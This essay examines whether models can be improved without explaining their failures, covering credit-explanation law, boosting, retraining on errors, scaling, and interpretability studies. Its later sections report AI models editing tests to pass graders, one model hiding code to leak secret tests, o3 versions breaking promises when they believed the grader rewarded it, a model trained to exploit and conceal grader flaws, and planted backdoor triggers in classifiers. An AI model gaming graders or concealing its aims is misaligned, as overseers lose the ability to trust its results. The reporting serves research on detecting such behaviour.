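American credit law holds people and machines to the same standard for explaining decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an application must give the applicant specific reasons or say that the applicant can request them. Regulation B, which implements the act, does not allow a lender to say only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or a qualifying score. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, whether an officer or a scoring system made the decision. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

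The bank has the same duty whether a loan officer or a neural network makes the decision, but compliance is harder to check for the officer. Nobody can repeat an officer's decision with only the applicant's accent changed to see whether the outcome would differ. A bank that uses a neural network can test whether the applicant's debts were a principal reason for a refusal, and it must do so because a post-hoc explanation is only an estimate. If the bank used the five-line rule instead, it could copy out the line that led to the refusal.

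European Union law sets stricter explanation requirements for automated decisions than for human ones. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. People subject to such decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. If a loan officer refuses someone on instinct, these provisions give the applicant no right to an explanation.

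In 2025 the court clarified what an explanation must contain. A phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment rated the customer a poor risk. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the assessment had used their personal data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might explain how different data would have changed the result. So EU law contains the double standard that Zerilli and colleagues object to, but the court asks for roughly the kind of explanation they recommend.

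A 2023 directive on consumer credit lets people ask for a clear explanation of a lender's assessment of whether they can repay, and for a human to review it. Here too, the right applies only if the lender uses automated processing to make the assessment. Member states had until 20 November 2025 to pass the necessary laws, which apply from 20 November 2026.

The EU's AI Act goes further by covering decisions that people make with the help of AI. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by such a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies to most uses the act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring. The rules for these uses were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but those rules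 include the ones that define which systems are high-risk, so an applicant would probably have difficulty relying on the right before December 2027.

None of these laws requires an interpretable model. The closest is Article 13 of the AI Act, one of the postponed rules, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. It doesn't specify a type of model, and a developer might satisfy it with good documentation and post-hoc explanations. The bank could therefore keep its neural network on both sides of the Atlantic, provided it could find out which facts led to each refusal.

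## Improving a model without knowing why the last one failed

These laws concern what the bank owes the people it refuses. They don't address whether its engineers can build a better network next year without finding out why this year's network made its 240 errors. The engineers can do this in some circumstances, and researchers have proved it for one method. How useful this is to the bank depends on how often those circumstances hold.

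### Boosting

Boosting combines many crude models into an accurate one. *A Short Introduction to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1999) introduces the idea with a gambler who asks an expert how to pick winning horses. The expert can't state a general set of rules, but when shown the data for a particular set of races, can offer a rule of thumb, such as betting on the horse that has won most often recently. The gambler then has to decide which races to show the expert next and how to combine the rules.

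Their algorithm, AdaBoost, settles both. It starts with m cases whose yes-or-no outcomes are known, gives each a weight of 1/m, and repeats four steps:

1. Train a simple model on the weighted cases.
2. Add up the weights of the cases it gets wrong. The total is its weighted error, e.
3. Give the model a vote of a = ½ ln((1 − e)/e), so that more accurate models count for more.
4. Multiply the weight of each missed case by exp(a) and the weight of every other case by exp(−a), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

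To judge a new case, every model casts its vote for yes or no, and the larger total wins.

Suppose the bank has ten past loans, each with a weight of 0.1, and the first rule misjudges three of them. Then e is 0.3 and a is ½ ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.42. The weight of each missed loan rises to 0.153 and that of each of the others falls to 0.065. After rescaling, the three missed loans weigh 0.167 each and the other seven 0.071 each, so the three carry exactly half the total weight. On the new weights the first rule is no better than a coin toss, which forces the next rule to find something different. If each later rule also misses three loans, but different ones, the rounds go like this:

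| Round | Loans missed | Weighted error e | Vote a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.300 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 6 | 0.214 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 7, 8, 9 | 0.136 | 0.92 |

Each rule alone misclassified 30% of the loans, but the three together classify all ten correctly. On loan 7, for example, the third rule is wrong with a vote of 0.92, but the other two outvote it with a combined 1.07. The algorithm required only a record of which loans each rule had misclassified, and it never used a reason for any of the mistakes.

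Freund and Schapire proved that the share of training cases the final vote gets wrong is at most the product of 2√(e(1 − e)) over all the rounds. Without the rescaling, a case's weight starts at 1/m, grows by a factor of exp(a) whenever a rule gets it wrong, and shrinks by the same factor whenever a rule gets it right. If the final vote gets a case wrong, the votes for the wrong answer were at least as large as the votes for the right one, so the case's weight is still at least 1/m. The share of such cases therefore can't exceed the total weight, which starts at 1 and is multiplied by 2√(e(1 − e)) in each round.

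This factor is below 1 whenever e is below one half. If every rule has a weighted error of at most 40%, the bound on the training error after T rounds is at most exp(−0.02T). After 400 rounds that is about 1 in 3,000, so the combined rules can't misclassify any loans in a training set of 2,000.

*The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning* (Schapire, 2002) gives guarantees for new cases only on the assumption that they come from the same distribution as the training cases. The original guarantee also weakened with every round of boosting, suggesting that long runs would overfit. Sometimes they did, but often the test error kept falling long after the training error had reached zero. On one set of letters, a single decision tree had a test error of 13.8%, while a boosted vote of trees had an error of 3.1%. Schapire and others later proposed an explanation based on the margin by which the vote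 favours the correct answer, but Breiman then found models with larger margins that did worse on new cases.

Boosting can produce interpretable models as well as black boxes. XGBoost and CatBoost, which did well in the comparisons on tabular data, descend from AdaBoost. The explainable boosting machine, whose curves people can read, also descends from AdaBoost.

### Training twice

AdaBoost combines many models. A simpler way to use mistakes is to train one network, find the training cases it gets wrong, and train another with those cases repeated many times. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Just Train Twice* on tasks where a shortcut works for most cases. In one task, a network must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the waterbirds in the training photographs are in front of water. A network trained in the ordinary way classified 97.3% of all test photographs correctly,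 but only 72.6% of those showing waterbirds on land.

The table gives accuracy for all cases and for the group on which each method did worst.

| Task | Ordinary training: all | Ordinary training: worst group | Trained twice: all | Trained twice: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 97.3% | 72.6% | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Blond hair or not | 95.6% | 47.2% | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| How two sentences relate | 82.4% | 67.9% | 78.6% | 72.6% |
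| Toxic comment or not | 92.6% | 57.4% | 91.1% | 69.3% |

Training twice closed about three quarters of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and a method that needs a group label, such as "waterbird on land", for every training case. It also lowered overall accuracy by about four points, so the second network was better only for someone who cared about the worst group.

It worked because the mistakes were concentrated where the shortcut failed. Waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training photographs but 19.1% of the first network's mistakes. Liu and colleagues then swapped every photograph in the list of mistakes for a random one from the same group, and accuracy on the worst group fell by only 0.7 points. The result therefore depended on the mix of groups in the list and hardly at all on the individual photographs.

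The method requires someone to choose how long to train the first network and how many times to repeat the photographs it got wrong. Liu and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best result for the worst group on a separate set of labelled photographs. When they instead chose the settings with the best average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on birds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on hair. As few as 119 labelled bird photographs were enough to avoid this, but whoever labelled them had to suspect already that the background was a problem. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) reports better results than Liu and colleagues with a different way of retraining, which also uses group labels, at least for the cases used to choose settings.

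### Larger models and checkable outcomes

Recent language models have improved mainly by two other routes, and neither requires anyone to explain a mistake. One is scale. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its average penalty for wrong predictions falls in a regular way as developers make the model larger and train it on more text. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws and often write them as

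L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the average penalty, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of text. E is the part of the penalty no model could avoid. Developers find E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to models they have already trained. If α is 0.3, for example, making N ten times larger halves the middle term. A developer can thus use the scores of earlier models alone to forecast how much better the next one will predict text, but not which mistakes will disappear.

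The other route is reinforcement learning on outcomes that a program can check. Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a programming problem, a grader runs each one against a set of tests, and two pass. One common method scores a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, then subtracts the average, here 0.25. Training then makes each successful solution more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and each failure less likely, with a weight of 0.25. The grader doesn't identify why the six failed. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the method works only on tasks the model can already do sometimes.

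The evaluation organisation METR measures progress by time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define this as the length of task that a model completes on half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On its first set of tasks, METR (2026) found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's chart as updated in November 2026. The new version adds much longer tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially on it. In METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also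 getting harder to measure.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Progress has been less impressive where no program can check the answer. Newsroom America credits reinforcement learning with gains in coding and mathematics, but says developers have more trouble using it when nobody can say exactly what counts as success, or when results take a long time. Choosing a research direction is one example. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

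Developers also study their models' failures and repair data and graders along the way, and nobody has tested whether a leading model could be built without doing so. Still, developers have done a very large part of the work while the models remained black boxes.

### Rahimi's alchemy and LeCun's steam engine

Ali Rahimi of Google compared machine learning to alchemy in a talk at the 2017 NIPS conference, where he was receiving an award. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*, he granted that alchemy had worked up to a point, since alchemists discovered metallurgy, glass-making and some medicines. But they also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi worried about systems that govern healthcare and influence elections, which he wanted people to build on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

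LeCun replied with a list of devices that came before their theories: the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He thought this happened because theorists prefer simple phenomena and study a complicated one only when it has become useful. He also thought that demanding theory first had already done harm, because researchers had dropped neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods with better guarantees, even though the networks worked. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light because the light is better there.

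Within hours Rahimi softened the demand to "simple experiments, simple theorems". LeCun agreed that these were good to have but doubted that many would be possible for neural networks, just as there is no general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity.

Boosting began with the theoretical question of whether any method slightly better than guessing could be turned into an accurate one. Schapire proved in 1989 that it could, and the first experiments came afterwards. AdaBoost then did better on new cases than the theory had predicted, and theorists had to explain why.

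LeCun's examples are good evidence that engineers can do without a theory, but they don't show that engineers can do without diagnosis. When the Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced much less lift than published tables had led them to expect, they built a wind tunnel, measured small model wings in it and found that the figures they had relied on were wrong. They found out why the glider failed without having a theory of flight. LeCun's inventors also had an advantage over the bank, because anyone can see that an engine has stopped or an aeroplane has crashed, whereas a bank can refuse good borrowers for years with no outward sign that something is wrong.

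### Failures that never reach the record

Retraining a model on its errors can correct only the errors that somebody has recorded. In the pneumonia records, most asthma patients had survived because of treatment, so whenever a rule called these survivors low-risk, AdaBoost would have counted the prediction as correct and reduced their weight.

The bank has a similar problem every day. Suppose its network evaluates 10,000 new applicants, approving 500 who later default and refusing 700 who would have repaid. The bank will learn about the 500 defaults but not the 700 mistaken refusals, because it never lent to those applicants. If it retrains on the errors it can see, the next network will be stricter. It will approve fewer people who default but refuse more who would have repaid, and the bank's records will show only the improvement. The bank could find some of the missing errors by approving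 a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse.

Errors in the training data cause a different problem. If a clerk records a repaid loan as a default, good rules will keep predicting repayment. AdaBoost will count each prediction as a miss and raise the loan's weight. If each rule has a weighted error of 30%, one miss multiplies a loan's weight by 7/3 relative to a loan the rule got right. After five misses in a row, the mislabelled loan weighs 69 times as much as a loan that every rule has judged correctly. Freund and Schapire cite experiments by Dietterich in which large numbers of such cases clearly harmed AdaBoost's performance. Later versions give less weight to cases that look too hard, but a list of errors doesn't show which of these are mislabelled and which are rare kinds of borrower. A person who examines the loans with the highest weights can often tell. Freund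 and Schapire consider this an advantage of the method, since those cases often turn out to be mislabelled or ambiguous.

Programs that check outcomes can also record a failure as a success. A grader for programming tasks checks whether the tests passed, and a model can make them pass by editing the tests. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on coding tasks without supervising how they reached a solution, and both learned to edit the tests. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions, and this code revealed information about a task's secret tests.

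### Equal scores and unequal behaviour

A shortcut that works in both the training and the test data produces no errors, so retraining has nothing to correct. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-lesion diagnosis network that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink was also a good clue in the test photographs, but it would be missing in use, when the network is supposed to help with the diagnosis before a doctor marks the skin. Retraining to correct the first network's errors would have helped only if the photographs had included enough unmarked cancers or marked harmless spots for that network to get wrong.

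In that example, using the shortcut improves accuracy on the data, so every well-trained network will tend to learn it. D'Amour and colleagues focused on cases where the data don't determine which solution a network learns. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test set (a Rashomon set). To see how differently such models behave outside the test set, they repeated the same training many times, changing only the random numbers it started from.

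Researchers trained the same image classifier 50 times. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points between runs. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, 24 times as large. A run's accuracy on ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on damaged ones. A larger classifier trained on far more data reached 55.5% on pixelated photographs, but its accuracy still varied between runs, with a standard deviation eight times as large as on ordinary photographs.

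The same thing happened with models meant for practical use. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a camera type missing from their training data than on the standard test. Two of the networks gave probabilities that were almost equally reliable for the four familiar camera types but clearly differed in reliability for the new one.

In a language experiment, the team trained 100 versions of a model that rates how similar two sentences are. The versions performed almost equally well on the usual test, with ratings that correlated with people's at between 0.87 and 0.90. The team then had each version compare sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with the same sentence about a man or a woman. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Choosing a version by its test score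 would therefore leave its reliance on gender largely to chance.

An engineer may therefore remove one fault, retrain, and get a network that has picked up a different shortcut, which the test score won't reveal if it stays the same or improves. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing the specific behaviour a user needs, for example by checking results for each skin type, using images from new equipment, or comparing pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. They also found signs that a model can meet such requirements without losing accuracy on the ordinary test. These tests don't require access to a model's internal computation, but someone has to think of what to test.

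### Learning to please the grader

A model can learn to please its grader as a shortcut. If the grader always rewards what the developers want, this model will behave identically to one that tries to do what the developers want, and both will get the same scores. Their behavior differs only when the grader is wrong or absent. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the tendency to try to please the grader reward-seeking. In one of its examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4.

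The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to measure whether the model was following the grader without mentioning a grader in the prompt, since a capable model might recognise a test. They instead changed the model's beliefs by training two copies of it, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy read that graders prefer one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style, and the other copy read the reverse. If both copies lean towards the style they believe the grader prefers, the model is following the grader. The opposing preferences matter because a model that reads only about the grader's taste might assume that users share it.

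They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more. The results changed much less over the run when the invented documents set two other parties, such as users and the leadership, against each other.

Another experiment was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives these rates of breaking the promise:

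| What the model had learned to believe | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and the leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and the leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but far less honest when it believed the opposite. A developer whose grader rewarded honesty would have seen promise-breaking fall from 24% to 9% and concluded that training was going well.

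The method also gave sensible results on the two models Redwood Research had trained. Learning to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. Redwood's staff had independently thought that the first model had taken to cheating more strongly.

The evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main sets of tasks. The versions tested were not the o3 that OpenAI released. But the following argument doesn't depend on those results. The usual way to fix a shortcut is to add training cases in which it fails. A model that works out what the grader will reward will get those cases right too, so the training has no error to penalise. Højmark and colleagues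 expect that training against bad behaviour may then teach such a model only what the grader checks.

### Knowing that a model failed and knowing why

To improve a model from its errors, the bank has to identify particular cases in which the output was wrong. It needs evidence that the model can't manipulate and that doesn't depend on the model's own decisions, as repayment does when the bank lends only to people the model approves. The cases have to come from the conditions in which the bank will use the model, and there have to be enough of them to affect training. If they are rare, someone may also have to know what they have in common. Liu and colleagues, for example, knew that their rare cases were birds on the wrong background.

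All of this is knowledge of where a model fails, not why. A person can sort 119 photographs by bird and background without knowing how the network represents water, or whether it does. But the two kinds of knowledge overlap when nobody has seen the failure yet, because no one sorts photographs by background, or tries a new camera, without some idea of what might go wrong. A guess about the cause often leads people to the cases needed for retraining.

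Knowing why a model failed also helps predict how long a repair will last. In the district where a lender's late reports make people seem to have missed payments, the bank's network wrongly refuses many applicants. If the bank learns that such people repay, it can retrain on those errors, and the next network will give missed payments in that district less weight. Wrongful refusals will fall, even though nobody at the bank knows about the late reports. But if the lender later fixes its reporting, missed payments there will indicate the same risk as elsewhere, and the network will still discount them and approve people it should refuse. The bank will find out when enough of those people have defaulted. An engineer who had traced the original errors to the lender could have corrected the dates instead, and the network would not have needed to treat the district differently.

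## What diagnosing failures has added

An engineer who traces a fault to a lender's late reports can make a more lasting repair than retraining would. But the search takes time that could have gone into gathering more cases and retraining. A fair comparison would give two teams the same faulty model and the same budget. One team would retrain on the recorded errors, and the other would look for the cause first. Someone else would then score both repaired models on new cases, including some in which the old shortcut fails. Published studies rarely come close to this. Researchers who develop a way of looking inside models usually report what they found with it, and seldom check how well a less laborious method would have done.

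### Early repairs to image classifiers

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus examined a network design that had won a leading image-recognition contest the year before. Such a network slides small filters across a picture. Each filter responds to a simple pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, and later layers respond to combinations of these patterns. Zeiler and Fergus took the strongest responses in each layer and worked backwards to the pixels that caused them. The first layer mostly picked up very fine and very coarse detail, with little in between, and the images for the second layer contained artefacts. They traced the artefacts to the first layer's filters, which moved four pixels at a time. They cut the step to two pixels and the width of the filters from 11 pixels to 7. The share of pictures whose correct label was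 missing from the network's five best guesses fell from 18.1% to 16.5%.

Looking inside the network showed Zeiler and Fergus which settings to change. But an engineer could also have tried several filter widths and steps and kept the best, and Zeiler and Fergus did not test how long that would have taken. They did try different layer sizes this way, and larger middle layers lowered the error further, to 16.0%.

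Six years later, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues described a fault that trial and error would have missed. Their paper, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. They studied a classifier that recognised horses well in a standard collection of photographs. Saliency maps often highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a photographer's tag. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the tag, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it labelled the car a horse.

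The test photographs had the same tags, so relying on the tags would have produced no errors for retraining to correct. Someone might have noticed the tag by looking through the horse pictures, but researchers had been using the collection for years before saliency maps showed Lapuschkin and colleagues where to look. They also wrote a program that grouped similar maps, so that a person could check a few groups instead of every picture.

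### Casper's challenge

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, argues that internal analysis should compete with simpler methods on the same task and get no extra credit for being difficult or interesting. His parable is based on a real failure in 2015, when Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas. In it, two researchers try to repair the classifier. Alice, an expert in internal analysis, identifies the neurons and weights that seem to process the faces of people and gorillas, and publishes a detailed account of how they work. When a colleague uses it to edit the network, the network begins to label gorillas as people. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks through the training pictures and notices that few show Black people. He suggests adding more and retraining, which mostly solves the problem.

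Casper invented the outcome, so the parable shows only that a simpler method might work better. Alice's difficulty resembles Rudin's point about troubleshooting, since her account of the network could be wrong as well as the network itself. But Bob also diagnosed the failure before retraining, by finding its cause in the data, and this took him much less work than Alice's approach took her.

To compare tools fairly, researchers need faults whose causes they already know. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore planted 12 faults in image classifiers by tampering with the training data. Each fault made a network misclassify images whenever a certain trigger appeared. The triggers were small patches pasted onto the image, changes to the style of the whole image, or ordinary things that a photograph might contain.

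They first tested 16 ways of making saliency maps, and measured how far the highlights were from the trigger. Some methods did slightly better than a program that only traces the edges in a picture. Occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time and records how the answer changes, stood out. Zeiler and Fergus had used it in their 2013 paper, and it requires no access to the network's internal computation. All 16 methods were given pictures that contained the trigger, which an engineer may not have. An engineer who does have such a picture can already see that the network gets it wrong.

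In a second test, which was closer to a real search, Casper and colleagues used nine methods that generate pictures designed to produce a chosen output, hoping the trigger would appear in them. People then took multiple-choice tests to identify the trigger from these pictures. Some methods were much more useful than others, and the best existing one came from earlier work by Casper and others. Triggers that changed a picture's style were very hard to find with any of the methods. The benchmark can rank these tools, but it didn't compare them with someone like Bob, who would have searched the training pictures for anything odd.

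### Sparse autoencoders and simpler probes

In language models, much of the internal analysis of recent years has relied on sparse autoencoders. At each point in a text, a language model holds thousands of numbers, called activations, which are hard to interpret one at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites these numbers as a combination of features, of which only a few are active at once. Its training minimises

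‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where x is the list of activations, fᵢ is the strength of feature i (never negative), and x̂ is the reconstruction of x from the features. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name, such as "legal language" or "refusing a request".

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, published in March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether such features were useful for the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt missing from the training examples. They compared detectors that used the features with a simple linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations fitted to labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar kinds of prompt. A detector limited to one autoencoder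 feature could not fit even the training examples well. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on the others. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Both detectors read the model's activations, so the result favours one internal method over another but doesn't show how either compares with methods that read only the prompt. The task also suited the probe. Training a probe requires knowing what to look for and labelling examples of it. An autoencoder learns its features from unlabelled text, so it may reveal things nobody had thought to look for, which the test did not measure.

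### Internal features as a reward

Probes can help to repair a model as well as monitor it. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used them to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a language model presents as fact. Reinforcement learning works well when a program can check the answer, but checking a long answer about history or medicine means looking up every claim. The researchers, at the interpretability company Goodfire, wanted to replace most of that checking with a signal from inside the model. They worked with Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, in four steps:

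1. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out about five million claims in Gemma's answers and checked them by searching the web. It found 23% of them to be unsupported.
2. The researchers trained probes on Gemma's activations to locate claims and predict which ones Gemini would reject.
3. Whenever a probe put the chance of a false claim at 70% or more, they asked Gemma to keep the claim, withdraw it or correct it.
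4. Two more probes predicted whether Gemini would accept the withdrawal or correction, and this prediction provided most of the reward for reinforcement learning.

The full system reduced Gemma's hallucinations by 58%, from about 17.5 false claims per answer, out of about 64 that could be checked, to about 7.4. The retrained model made 15.8 false claims without inserted corrections, a reduction of 10%. When the system inserted corrections as the model wrote, the number fell to 9.6, a further 35 points. The corrections seem to make the model more careful in the rest of the answer. The last 13 points come from the false claims that the corrections fixed or withdrew, minus the true claims that the model wrongly withdrew.

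Two of the comparisons used the same probe to find errors and also inserted corrections into the text:

| Model | Total reduction | Fewer false claims without interruption | More careful after corrections | False claims resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 31% | 0 | 26 | 5 |
| Gemma fine-tuned on the reward probes' training data | 39% | about 0 | 33 | 8 |
| Gemma trained with feature rewards (best of 32 corrections) | 58% | 10 | 35 | 13 |

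More than half of the total reduction therefore required no retraining. The 58% also depended slightly on letting the probes choose among 32 candidate corrections from the retrained model, while the original Gemma wrote only one. With one correction each, the retrained model achieved about 57%, so reinforcement learning added roughly 25 points. Reinforcement learning also did better than ordinary fine-tuning, though the researchers evaluated the fine-tuned model only once. A user who ran the retrained model without the probes would get only the 10% reduction.

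The study never tested the system without the probe that finds the errors, so it does not show how well the whole system would work without internal access. It does include a partial test of the reward, in which Gemma wrote 256 possible responses to each flagged claim and either the probes or Gemma's own written scores determined which to use. Selecting responses with the probes resolved 34% of the false claims that the system had caught, while selecting them with Gemma's scores resolved 22%. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's written scores made the model hallucinate more, but repeating that experiment with the final method would have cost too much. The activations evidently held information about errors that Gemma's written scores did not.

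A stronger baseline would reward the model directly with Gemini's verdicts. Prasad and colleagues estimate that 300 steps of training this way would have cost at least $344,000 in web searches, compared with about $3,800 for the probes. The $3,800 excludes the searches Gemini made to label the probes' training data. Those would add roughly $60,000 at the same price per search, so the probes would still be several times cheaper. The reported comparisons do not include a cheaper baseline, in which a small separate model reads only the text and learns from the same labels.

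The method also has faults that the 58% figure doesn't reflect. The probes caught only 56% of the false claims. They also flagged about one true claim per answer. The retrained model almost never stood by a true claim once it was flagged, whereas the original model did 29% to 44% of the time. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken correction disrupted what followed. In one answer about a real Supreme Court case, the model kept discussing the case and then denying any knowledge of it.

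Rewarding a model for satisfying a detector can teach it to fool the detector. To guard against this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on an unchanged copy of Gemma that read the retrained model's text, so changes to the retrained model's activations could affect its reward only through what it wrote. They found no sign that it had learned to fool the probes, but acknowledge that it might with longer training.

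Using features as rewards is a success for internal analysis, but it is hardly diagnosis, because the probes estimate where the model is wrong without explaining why it invented a court case or a date. They produce a record of errors with fewer resources, and the training then works much like other retraining on errors.

### Tracing broad misbehaviour to its source

A 2025 study by OpenAI came closer to finding a cause. Other researchers had discovered that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect in GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before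 and after fine-tuning. In ordinary text, one of the features that had become more active responded to quotations from morally dubious characters.

To test whether this feature caused the misbehaviour, the researchers added it to the original model's activations, which made that model misbehave, and subtracted it from the fine-tuned model's activations, which reduced the misbehaviour. So the fine-tuning had apparently strengthened a general tendency to answer like a disreputable character, and bad car advice was only one expression of it. This would not have been clear from a list of the model's wrong answers.

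The repair was much simpler than the diagnosis. Fine-tuning the model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behaviour, and anyone could have tried this without knowing about the feature. Part of the diagnosis was also possible without examining the model's internals. When the team trained a reasoning model to give bad answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

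Internal analysis may be more useful as an early warning. In some experiments, the feature was already more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the researchers' behavioural test still found no misaligned answers. A developer who saw this could remove the bad data before the behaviour appeared. But the researchers did not compare the feature with a larger or more varied behavioural test that required the same resources, so it is unclear how much earlier the warning came.

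### A search for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams with different levels of access investigated the same language model. Marks and colleagues had trained the model on invented documents about supposed flaws in the programs that grade language models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited flaws it had seen only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from its graders.

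Four teams, none of which knew about this aim, had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the answer. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed.

The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the exercise cannot show which absence explains its failure. The data clearly mattered a great deal, because it contained the documents about the graders' flaws, and finding those documents largely revealed the aim. Sparse autoencoders helped some investigators search, but ordinary text searches could also find such documents. A fairer design would have included teams with the data but not the weights, and others with the weights but not the data. It would also have needed more than four teams, since one team's failure could be bad luck.

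### Finding faults in the data before training

If the training data holds the best clues, developers could search it before training on it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to Dolci, a widely used public dataset for teaching language models which answers people prefer. Each entry has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The researchers identified which features were more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, and predicted that training would strengthen those features.

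Across groups of related features, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how the model's answers changed. The figure was lower, at 58%, for predictions about particular kinds of prompt, partly because some of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data.

The analysis showed that some entries taught the model to comply with unsafe requests. Standard safety tests confirmed that it refused fewer harmful requests after training on Dolci than before. These tests use only the model's outputs, so a developer who ran them after training would also have noticed the decline, but would not have learned which entries caused it. The main experiments did not test whether those entries could be found without internal access, for example by having a language model read samples of the data and describe how the preferred answers differed. The study therefore shows that the method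 finds faults, but not that it finds more than a simpler search would.

Bhalla and colleagues did compare several repairs. One of them, reward shaping, changes what the training rewards:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ s(x, y)

Here r is the original reward for answer y to prompt x, s is an internal measure of how strongly the answer shows an unwanted trait, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the original reward is 1.2 for an answer full of bold type and 1.0 for an equally useful plain one. If s is 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second, a λ of 0.3 lowers the first reward to 0.9, so training favours the plain answer. If s measures a wanted trait, such as refusing harmful requests, reversing the sign of the penalty rewards that trait.

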